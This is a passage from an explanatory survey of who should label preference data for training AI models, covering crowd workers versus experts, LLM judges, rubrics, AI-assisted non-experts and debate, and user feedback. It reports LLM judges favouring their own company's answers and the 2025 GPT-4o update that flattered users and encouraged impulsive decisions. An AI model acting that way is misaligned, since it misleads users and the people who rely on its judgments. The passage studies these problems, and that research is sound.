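A direct test would have experts and crowd workers label the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions, tools and number of labels per pair. The researchers would train one model on each set of labels, from the same starting point, and have independent experts compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. None of these experiments meets all these conditions. NVIDIA gave its groups different prompts, Skywork AI varied the tools but not the people, and Google's experts labelled a specially chosen set of ads.

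MultiPref already contains labels from both crowd workers and experts for the same comparisons, so researchers could run a general-purpose version of the experiment without collecting new training labels. A medical or legal version would need new labels. It should also include many questions where the wrong answer reads better than the right one, because experts should help most on those, according to the theory.

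If independent experts really prefer one model's answers 55% of the time, it would take about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training each model several times would also help, because two training runs on the same labels can produce different models by chance.

Training a third model on as many crowd labels as the expert budget allows would show whether expert labels are worth their higher price, not just whether they are better one for one. The money for one expert label could buy several crowd labels, on the same pair or on new ones.

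## Tests of AI labellers and of non-experts with assistance

Language models, like crowd workers, are a cheap substitute for expert labellers. A model can label thousands of answers in the time a specialist needs for a few, and recent models contain a great deal of knowledge about medicine, law and science. If their labels are as good as an expert's, developers need experts for very little of the labelling. Developers could also give human labellers a model's help, so that people without specialist training could judge answers in a specialist's field.

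### From written principles to machine labels

In 2022, *Constitutional AI* introduced a method in which a model supplies the preference labels instead of a person. Anthropic's researchers wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harm. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had models apply it in two stages.

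The first stage produced better training examples. The researchers took an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant complied. They then told the same model to criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it. After several rounds with different principles, they trained a model on the final rewrites.

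The second stage produced the labels:

1. The retrained model writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles, picked at random. One principle asks which answer a wise and polite person would be likelier to give.
3. The feedback model's probability for each answer becomes the label. If it puts 80% on the first answer, the label is 0.8, which keeps its doubt on record.
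4. A reward model trains on these labels, and reinforcement learning goes ahead as in RLHF.

The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons about harm, and people supplied all 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness. Crowd workers found the assistant trained on AI feedback less harmful than the one trained on human labels. Part of this difference may come from a change in instructions. The older human labels had favoured evasive answers, but the researchers told these crowd workers to prefer answers that explained the assistant's objection.

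Machine labels also had faults, and too much training on them made the assistant harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave one option nearly all the probability every time, and the researchers had to limit the probabilities to between 40% and 60% to avoid extreme behaviour.

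The experiment is good evidence that a model can replace crowd workers in labelling harms that most readers recognise. It provides little evidence about the nurse's dosing question. Developers can give the feedback model a principle that favours the safer dose, but the model must still identify which dose is safer.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which replaces a list of principles with long explanations of the values it wants Claude to have. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and later versions of Claude can learn from both. Anthropic asked experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology for comments. It also gives Claude separate guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, because these often contain details that Claude lacks by default. Experts can therefore influence many labels by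 improving these documents instead of labelling data themselves. The announcement gives no figures on how well Claude's rankings match those of specialists.

### LLM judges compared with experts

Kumar and colleagues, whose crowd workers were more generous than experts about emotional support, put the same 21 questions to three language models. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, had the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro mark written exam answers as right or wrong and checked its marks against those of medical experts. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether LLM judges object when a chatbot answers confidently although the patient has left out something important. The kappas were:

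| | LLM judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Lasik and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Afrasyab | 0.26 to 0.55 | 0.47 |

The first two judges have similar kappas, but the emotional-support judge agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other, while the exam judge fell well short of that. The Polish experts rarely disagreed because they had a reference answer and only had to say whether the new answer was correct. Their agreement score of 0.92 is uncertain because it comes from 15 control answers and excludes one of the six experts, whose labels differed too much from the others'.

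Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro in their main comparison. On 15 of the 21 questions, it agreed with the experts more closely than a typical pair of experts agreed overall. Its agreement with the experts tended to be higher on questions where they agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67, against 0.17 for the crowd). As with the crowd, comparing the model with the median expert rating makes it look slightly better than it is. Because people wrote all the replies, the experiment could not test whether a model favours its own writing.

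In the Polish study, the judge marked 270 of 743 answers correct and the experts 220. These totals and the kappa imply that the judge accepted about 83 answers the experts had rejected, and rejected about 33 they had accepted. By the experts' standard, it was wrong about 15% of the time on both good and bad answers. Because most answers were bad, about three in ten of those it accepted were wrong. A developer who kept only the accepted answers for training would teach the model many errors. The share of accepted answers that were wrong would be lower for a chatbot that made fewer mistakes, and the four models that wrote these answers were fairly small.

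A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found that the judge often relied on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference and missed errors elsewhere in the answer. Some answers gave the right diagnosis but added unnecessary and incorrect detail, and others used medical terms that do not exist in Polish. Other disagreements arose because the answer addressed a reasonable reading of the question that the exam's answer key did not cover.

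### Confident answers with information missing

Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A careful chatbot should then ask for the missing facts or say that its advice depends on them. Four models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) answered every prompt, and the same four judged all 200 answers. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, also a physician, judged 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or what the LLM judges had decided.

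The stricter clinician rated 52% of these answers as suitably cautious, the other clinician 70%, and the four AI judges between 66% and 84%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other one. How serious the leniency is therefore depends on which clinician is right, and no answer key can settle that. The four models scored 92% to 96% on questions from a medical licensing exam, so their leniency is unlikely to come from a lack of medical knowledge.

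Using several judges did not solve the problem. All four judges accepted 31 of the 50 answers, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of those 31 and the more lenient clinician rejected five. The judges agreed with one another more (0.65) than the two independent clinicians did (0.47), so they may share a mistake, as members of a crowd can. Requiring approval from all four judges, rather than two, brought the panel's decisions closer to the stricter clinician's, but 50 answers are too few to show which rule is better.

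Judges also seemed to favour models from their own company. GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own answers, while the other judges accepted 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards all the models, but its own answers still had an advantage of about 11 points after adjusting for that. This advantage alone could be due to chance, but the pattern across all four companies is harder to explain by chance. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four for caution when it was the only judge, and third when only the other three judged it.

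The deletions were crude, and of the 33 different prompts behind the 50 answers, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered properly. But on the answers where Afrasyab considered important clinical information truly missing, the gap between the judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 points. Bad prompts therefore do not seem to explain the leniency, although this check relies on Afrasyab's own sorting of the prompts.

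### Tasks that suit an LLM judge

LLM judges do best when the evidence for a label is in the text itself. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts agreed well on whether a supporter gave practical advice or asked about the other person's experience, and the model matched them on such questions. Experts agreed much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of someone's feelings, which requires the labeller to guess what the supporter meant.

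In many of the failures, the judge did not notice that the answer left something out. Afrasyab's judges overlooked the need to ask the patient another question, and the LLM judge in Szymanski and colleagues' experiment overlooked a missing warning about the ketogenic diet. An expert knows what an answer should include, which a judge working from the text alone may not. These comparisons across studies are only suggestive, because the judges, subjects and instructions differed.

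Research ideas are another example because their feasibility depends on facts about laboratories, data and budgets that a proposal may not mention. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-generated ideas from active researchers and tested 14 models as judges. The models disagreed with the researchers most about feasibility. *LigBench* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which an LLM judge agreed with PhD-level AI researchers on 71% to 79% of 100 pairs, depending on which quality was being judged. But guessing would match the researchers on about half the pairs, and with 100 pairs each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

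An LLM judge's verdicts can also change when its instructions are reworded. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) asked judges which of two research ideas was more novel, and each change of prompt reversed or otherwise altered between 13.0% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. A judge's good result with one prompt may therefore not hold after someone edits the prompt.

A less demanding use is triage, in which the model sorts the answers and people review the doubtful ones. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) recommend this for education in *IDEAlign*. To measure which comments express the same idea, they asked experts to pick the odd one out among comments on pupils' maths reasoning and feedback to pupils. LLM judges came 11% to 18% closer to the experts than other automatic methods did, but still fell short of the experts.

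Triage works only if the model's mistakes are among the answers it sends for review. In Afrasyab's study, both clinicians agreed with the judges on all six answers that the judges unanimously rejected, but at least one clinician disagreed on many of the answers that the judges unanimously accepted. If this held in a larger study, a developer could let the judges reject answers on their own and have experts check a sample of the accepted ones.

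### Experts write the rubric and a model applies it

In HealthBench, physicians decide what a good answer must contain, and a model checks whether it does. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 checks each criterion separately, and the points add up to a score.

Under the dosing rubric described earlier, an answer that gives the right dose and the advice about kidney function, but also recommends a drug the patient should not have, gets 5 + 2 − 5 = 2 points out of 7. With more criteria, an answer could offset the penalty for the dangerous drug with points earned elsewhere. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, limits this by giving no credit to answers that meet fewer than ten.

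To check the grader, OpenAI compared it with the physician marks that Borgohain and Mariathas later analysed. They report a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. An F1 score combines two things: how often the grader is right when it marks a criterion "met", and how many of the physicians' "met" marks it finds. Macro F1 averages this score with the same score for "not met". If the grader marks "met" as often as the physicians do, then

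macro F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

so 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. The physicians' own kappa was about 0.36, which corresponds to a macro F1 of 0.68. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other, but that is not a high standard. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the graded cases and got 0.707, so the result is at least reproducible.

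*Does the Citation Matter?* also reused the physicians' rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. GPT-4.1 checked 3,474 summaries against 41,180 criteria, far more than a group of physicians could easily check. However, the 0.709 agreement figure comes from physician marks on only 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies across many conversations, while 85% of the criteria in the Google study were specific to one conversation. A specific criterion, such as stating a particular dose, may be easier to check than a general one about suitable caution, or it may be harder because it requires more medical knowledge, and the published agreement figure can't show which.

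The same scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, an LLM judge applies the rubric, and the total replaces the reward model's score. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this produced better instruction-following than reward models trained on preferences, and other work in which rubrics outperformed a judge's single overall score in medicine and science. In their own legal tasks, though, both the LLM graders and the attorneys recovered the intended order better from comparisons than from rubric scores. Reinforcement learning would also reward any answer that the judge wrongly marks as meeting a criterion, so a judge that is accurate enough for testing may not be accurate enough for training.

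### Whether a model can write the rubric too

If a model could also write the rubric, experts would have even less to do. Yang and colleagues note that much of the work on rubric rewards assumes that rubrics generated from reference answers are about as informative as those written by specialists. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested models' rubrics against human ones on 1,147 pairs of answers. Each judge chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with a human-written one:

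| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Each of the seven judges in this comparison scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with its own. The judges could apply good criteria but didn't come up with them. Having a judge write more rubrics made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% even with 32 rubrics of its own per question, but reached 75% with two criteria from the human rubric.

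In one question, a user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric covered the accuracy of the calculation, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked. The gap in accuracy between model and human rubrics was especially wide on safety questions. In one version of the test, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on these questions 25% of the time with its own rubrics and 91% of the time with human ones.

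The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. The researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges did worse than chance when they had no rubric. The questions covered general chat, coding, science and safety, but not clinical or legal work. The test therefore compares people with models, and cannot show how much better a physician's rubric would be than a careful lay person's.

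Even with human rubrics, the judges still chose wrongly on about 15% of pairs or more. In one programming task, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge marked one answer as lacking this code but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

*RubricRAG* (2026) had a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, write rubrics for medical questions from HealthBench and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. The model's rubrics captured some of the general intent but missed many of the clinical details. They were closest to the physicians' when the model was first given existing rubrics for similar questions, which requires someone to have written good ones. Similarity to a physician's rubric is only an indirect measure of quality, because two different rubrics can rank the same answers in the same order.

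An AI labeller can be less accurate with a poor rubric than with none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. For now, a developer with a limited expert budget seems better off spending some of it on expert-written rubrics than leaving the criteria to a model.

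### Non-experts with a model's help

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to test whether people can supervise a model that is more capable than they are. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and that of the experts who check the result. The non-experts try to produce correct answers or labels with the model's help but without consulting an expert, and experts then score their work. If the non-experts come close to the expert standard, the same kind of help might also work on questions that no expert can check. More immediately, developers could use assisted crowd workers for routine labelling in specialised fields.

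Researchers can also create the gap artificially, for example by letting a model read a whole scientific paper while showing the labellers only its abstract. People who have read the whole paper then serve as the experts. This is cheaper than hiring specialists, but it tests the effect of lacking information rather than lacking training.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of non-experts with AI assistance in 2022. Participants chatted with an unreliable model while answering multiple-choice exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. They did better with the model than they did unaided, and better than the model did alone.

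Debate gives the labeller two opposing accounts to compare. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who couldn't read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

These results are encouraging, but a quotation can settle a question about a story more easily than one about a patient. If one model quotes a warning about taking two medicines together, a lay judge still has to work out whether it applies to this patient's dose and kidney function. Non-experts did badly on GPQA's science questions even when they could search the whole web. Debate might still help with the antibiotic question, because the opposing model could mention an interaction that the labeller would not have thought to look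 up.

A model's criticism can also mislead. *Constitutional AI* found that its model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Labellers for Skywork-Reward-V2 produced more useful labels with search engines, language models and detailed rules, but they received all of these together, so the experiment can't isolate the language models' contribution. A direct test in medicine would give crowd workers two opposing arguments about each answer and compare their labels with those of pharmacists who judged the same answers independently.

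### How many expert labels a check needs

Any developer who uses LLM judges, rubrics or assisted crowd workers in a specialised field still needs expert labels to check whether these methods work. Published checks are often small. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared its rubric grader with two physicians on 50 cases, and Afrasyab used 50 answers and three raters. Kumar and colleagues collected 3,150 expert labels, but with only three experts and 50 conversations for each question.

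A sample of 50 answers is enough to detect a large problem but not a moderate one. The Polish judge agreed with the experts on about 84% of answers. If a developer measured that rate on 50 answers, the 95% margin of error would be about ten percentage points. With 200 answers it would be about five points, and with the 743 in the Polish study it was under three.

A reasonable check might therefore have two experts label each of 200 answers, since the developer also needs to know how often the experts agree. That requires 400 usable labels. Lasik and colleagues collected 1,200 labels and discarded about 30% of them because of missing marks, faulty questions or the outlying expert. With similar losses, a developer would have to order nearly 600 labels to end up with 400.

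The developer can reuse these labels to test another judge or a new prompt, as *Does the Citation Matter?* did with HealthBench's physician marks. But the labels become less informative as training changes the model's answers, so the developer should also have experts label new answers sampled during training. Four rounds of checking would take about 2,300 expert labels, just over 1% of the number of machine labels Anthropic used in 2022.

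## Surveys comparing labellers with the people who use the system

A pharmacist can correctly label the dose in an answer about an antibiotic and still be the wrong person to judge the rest of it. The patient may not know what "renal" means, may care more about staying out of hospital than about living as long as possible, or may have asked a vaguer question than any the pharmacist was given to label. Labellers can therefore differ from users in their values, culture, needs, reading level and the prompts they work on, and more training in pharmacology would not fix any of these differences.

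### Different groups judging the same answers

OpenAI's contractors in 2022 were mostly under 35, and nearly half of those who answered its survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi. This matters for alignment only if other people would have given different labels. To find out whether they would, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026.

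The participants judged answers from a single pool of 1,761, all to prompts about gender, so topic could not explain differences between groups. The researchers generated the answers with an open model without safety filtering so that some would be objectionable. Each participant rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

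A regression then separated the effects of gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country. It found these differences:

| Group | Compared with | Quality | Reported difference | Share if the comparison group is at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 20.9% lower | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher | 56% |
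| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher | 61% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower | 37% |

The last column assumes that the percentages are changes in odds, as is usual for this kind of regression. The differences are real but smaller than they look from the percentages. For example, if half of the women rated an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, about 45% of the men would.

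The paper reports no difference between Americans and Germans, although the regression included country. The United States and Germany are both rich Western countries, so this is little evidence about users in Nigeria or Indonesia. Political views also made no significant difference to judgments of toxicity.

Members of the same group often disagreed too. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so a developer who knows a labeller's group still can't predict that person's label well. Ali and colleagues report that ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, but this counts even a 4 and a 5 as disagreement, and three people choosing at random on a five-point scale would differ 96% of the time.

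### Models trained on one group's labels

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, using direct preference optimisation. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

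In each case, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings did better on the quality being rated. Liberals and White participants had given the original answers lower marks for emotional awareness, and women had found more of them toxic. The reason may simply be that strict labellers identify more faults for training to correct.

However, the researchers scored the results with another language model, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied the same standard of emotional awareness to every model. Black participants, who had found the original answers more emotionally aware than White participants did, might have preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings. The experiment shows that the choice of labellers changes a model's behaviour, but it does not show which model each group of users would like best.

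How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, including conflicting ones | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of only the majority rating reduced toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the 0.035 gap between women's and men's ratings. Part of this reduction could be due to the amount of data, especially in the last row, since people agreed fully on only about one answer in seven. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all. A developer who pays for a varied panel and then takes a majority vote may therefore lose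 much of the benefit.

These results may not carry over to other subjects, such as medicine, because all the prompts were about gender. The sample also had too few conservatives, older adults and people from gender minorities to represent either country.

### More countries and more varied answers

Two public datasets cover more of the world. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024, with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. PRISM links each person's ratings to a survey about who they are and what they want from a chatbot. The 21 models are now long out of date, and 1,500 people are too few to describe most of the 75 countries separately.

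Community Alignment, which Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, covers only five countries but has nearly 200,000 comparisons. Zhang's team also surveyed 15,000 people and found that respondents' preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models did.

This creates a problem that better recruitment can't solve. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job abroad against their parents' wishes, and both candidate answers put the career first. A labeller who thinks family should come first still has to choose one, and the label doesn't show that view. To learn what such labellers prefer, the developer has to generate answers that differ in their values.

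Both datasets describe labellers by characteristics such as age and gender. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) object that these characteristics don't show which part of a person's background affected a particular judgment. For example, a nurse who is also a mother might judge one answer as a nurse and the next as a mother.

In one study, 30 crowd workers rated the fairness of short texts, named the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, highlighted the words that had influenced them and explained their reasoning. Workers drew on different parts of their identity for different judgments. The task also led some workers to consider other people's perspectives, change their view or admit that they knew too little about the situation.

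The process was slow and left some workers emotionally exposed. An introduction and two rounds of judgments took an average of 32 minutes per person. Arzberger and colleagues did not train a model on the explanations, so it is unknown whether the explanations would improve one. They might be most useful for a small sample of disputed answers, where a developer needs to know why people disagree.

### Lived experience and reading level

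In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that expertise should mean lived experience rather than academic credentials. They started with 30,897 papers from seven conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and reviewed the 346 that dealt in depth with how people label data. They concluded that developers rely too much on formal qualifications and treat the knowledge of disabled people, linguistic minorities and others as noise.

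One of Munir and colleagues' examples is text simplification, rewriting a text so that more people can understand it. They write that academic and clinical experts frequently overestimate how much people with intellectual disabilities understand, which makes the experts' labels invalid for those readers. Their only source for this is *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024).

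That study does not support the claim, because no expert in it estimated how much anyone would understand. Its review of earlier work mentions an example of the opposite mistake. In a German experiment, 28 people with intellectual disabilities had hardly any problems with negation and personal pronouns, which were supposed to be too difficult for such readers.

Säuberli and colleagues found large differences between groups of readers. They recruited 18 people with intellectual disabilities from an educational programme in Austria and 18 people without, most of them current or former students. Each person read 12 German texts on a tablet. Trained professionals had simplified some of the texts, a language model had simplified others, and the rest were originals. After each text, they rated its difficulty and answered four multiple-choice questions with the text still available.

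The readers with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.8% for the other group. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, the first group knew about 30% of the answers and the second about 90%.

Readers without disabilities found the language model's versions as hard as the originals or harder. Readers with disabilities rated them slightly easier, but their answers to the questions showed a modest benefit at most. A developer who relied on the first group would have rejected the model, while one who relied on the second group's ratings might have approved it even though it didn't make the texts much easier to understand.

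Reading speed was mostly a poor guide to which version of a text was easier. Readers with intellectual disabilities averaged 203 words per minute, compared with 168 for the other readers, because some of them skimmed or skipped the texts. Säuberli and colleagues found that comprehension questions were the most reliable measure for readers with intellectual disabilities, and difficulty ratings the least reliable.

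The study is small, and its language model is much weaker than current ones. Both groups also did best on the comprehension questions with the professionals' versions, which gives some support for professional expertise. However, only the intended readers could show how clear those versions were to them.

Munir and colleagues cite two other studies as evidence for the value of lived experience, both on tasks where a medical licence would not help much. In one, language models underestimated ableism (prejudice against disabled people) that disabled people recognised. In the other, labellers from a region flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders called the same depictions representative.

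The review's broader claim that lived experience produces more accurate labels is harder to assess. The review supports it with one study, which found unpaid volunteers more accurate than paid crowd workers on specialised data. Elsewhere, it cites the same study as evidence that volunteers do better because they are more motivated. Either explanation could be right, but neither shows that people with lived experience would judge a dose better than physicians would.

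Recruiting labellers who resemble the users may not be enough if they are afraid to say what they think. Munir and colleagues describe workers in poorer countries who suppress their own views and guess what the client wants, because the client may refuse to pay for an unexpected label. A developer who wants honest labels on questions of culture should therefore pay for them even when they differ from the majority's.

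### Prompts that labellers never see

Well-chosen labellers can still leave important topics unlabelled. NVIDIA's labellers for HelpSteer3, for example, skipped requests for medical advice, so their labels provide no direct evidence for training a reward model to recognise a good medical answer.

A standard accuracy test can hide this gap. Suppose a reward model chooses the better answer for 90% of general prompts and 65% of medical ones. If 2% of the test prompts are medical, its overall accuracy is 89.5%. If a hospital uses it in a chatbot where 30% of the questions are medical, accuracy falls to 82.5% with the same model and labellers.

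A developer can check whether the labelled data matches real use by sorting a sample of users' questions by topic and comparing the two. If medicine makes up 2% of the labels but 30% of the questions, the developer can collect more medical labels or give the existing ones more weight. Extra weight doesn't help if there are no medical labels, and it increases the effect of any mistakes in a small set.

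Users' questions can also differ in form. Patients leave out their weight, misspell drug names and mention the important symptom last. PRISM partly addresses this by letting participants choose what to talk about, though paid participants may ask different questions from people worried about their health.

Equipment also affects whose questions a dataset contains. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and most labelling tasks don't work on one. If those people can't take part, the dataset probably lacks prompts phrased the way they would ask, as well as their labels.

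### Three roles in one medical answer

Deciding who should label an answer is easier once the developer knows what the label is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles a labeller can have:

- **Extension:** the labeller applies the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time to decide themselves. A good labeller in this role predicts what the designers would say, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with.
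- **Evidence:** the labeller helps the designers find something out. This can be a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or what a community believes, such as whether most people would find a word offensive.
- **Authority:** the labeller helps to decide how the system should behave, as a representative of the people it affects. The designers then have a reason to follow the decision even if they think it is wrong.

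Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly extension, because OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. Anthropic's 2022 assistant was closer to evidence, since the company let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves.

A single medical answer can need all three roles. Suppose a man of 82 with failing kidneys asks a chatbot how much of an antibiotic to take, and whether he should start dialysis, which might prolong his life but would mean spending three days a week in a clinic. Coyne discusses medication doses but not this case, so the table extends the framework to it:

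| Part of the answer | Role | Who should judge it | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the dose is right | Evidence about a fact | Pharmacists or kidney specialists | Is this dose correct for this patient? |
| Whether the explanation is clear | Evidence about readers | Older patients with varied reading levels | How much would you take, and when would you call a doctor? |
| Whether the chatbot should recommend for or against dialysis | Authority | A representative panel of the public, including patients | Should the chatbot take a side on this? |
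| Whether the tone is formal or chatty | Extension | Labellers who know the company's style | Which answer fits our guidelines? |

The clarity question tests whether patients understand the text instead of asking for their opinion of it, because people can find a text easy and still misunderstand it. A pharmacist has to write the answer key, so both patients and pharmacists are needed.

The question about dialysis is different because a specialist can say how long patients like this man usually survive with and without treatment, but has no special authority to say how much an extra year is worth to him. A public panel can't decide that for him either, but it can decide whether a chatbot should recommend a choice or describe the options and ask what matters to him. The developer should not remove panel members for holding unusual views.

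An ordinary preference label combines all these qualities in one choice. If one answer has the right dose but pushes dialysis, and the other has a slightly wrong dose but respects the patient's wishes, the labeller must decide which fault is worse, and the label doesn't record how they decided. Coyne therefore recommends collecting a separate label for each quality from people suited to judge it.

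Someone still has to combine the separate labels into one score. Coyne admits this and suggests asking again, at that level, whether the designers, the evidence or the public should settle conflicts between qualities. This leaves open who decides which role applies. In medicine, a partial solution is to require accuracy, so that an answer with a dangerous dose fails however clear or respectful it is.

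Most labelling projects also fall short of what the authority role requires. Coyne argues that a lone labeller has no authority, and that a group gains it only if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to give their decisions weight. People who sign up to Prolific are not a random selection, even when researchers balance them by gender and politics. A company that filters its panel and then says the public decided would be shifting responsibility for choices it largely made itself.

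### Letting users do the labelling

Users could also supply the labels themselves. They send the real prompts to meet their own needs, so they don't have to guess what someone else would value. ChatGPT users can already rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives OpenAI far more judgments than a panel of labellers could.

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed the risk. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

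In May 2025, OpenAI published a detailed account titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

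The ratings were one of several possible causes. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

The tests before the release are more informative about who should judge a model. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

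The case shows that labels from the right people can still measure the wrong thing, because a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it. A patient who wants to stop taking a medicine may like being told the decision is brave, and may not discover the harm until weeks later, if at all. The case doesn't show that a pharmacist would have noticed the problem, since the testers were experts in how models behave, not in medicine or law.

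The case fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy is worst when the people who ask the questions also label the answers. Pharmacists could limit the damage in medicine by checking a sample of the highly rated answers for errors that users are unlikely to notice.

User ratings are more trustworthy when users can observe the result themselves. Users know whether an explanation confused them, a tone upset them or the chatbot ignored their question. Developers can assess other qualities by asking users later, for example, whether the patient took the right dose or a doctor had to correct the advice. Few users would reply, and those who did might not be typical, but their answers would reflect what happened after the conversation.

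After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and would be prepared to block a release over behaviour such as sycophancy even if user tests looked good. This gives expert testers something close to a veto, which works well for errors that users can't see. It works less well for questions of taste, because a small group of testers inside a company may differ from users as much as hired labellers do.

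## Pay and supply figures: what expert labels cost

In late 2026, recruiters for AI training work mostly advertised $100 to $250 an hour to physicians and $55 to $200 to lawyers, while AI training work of all kinds paid about $31 an hour on average. These are mostly advertised rates, so they don't show how many paid hours a labeller gets or what the AI company pays the recruiter.

### What labellers earn

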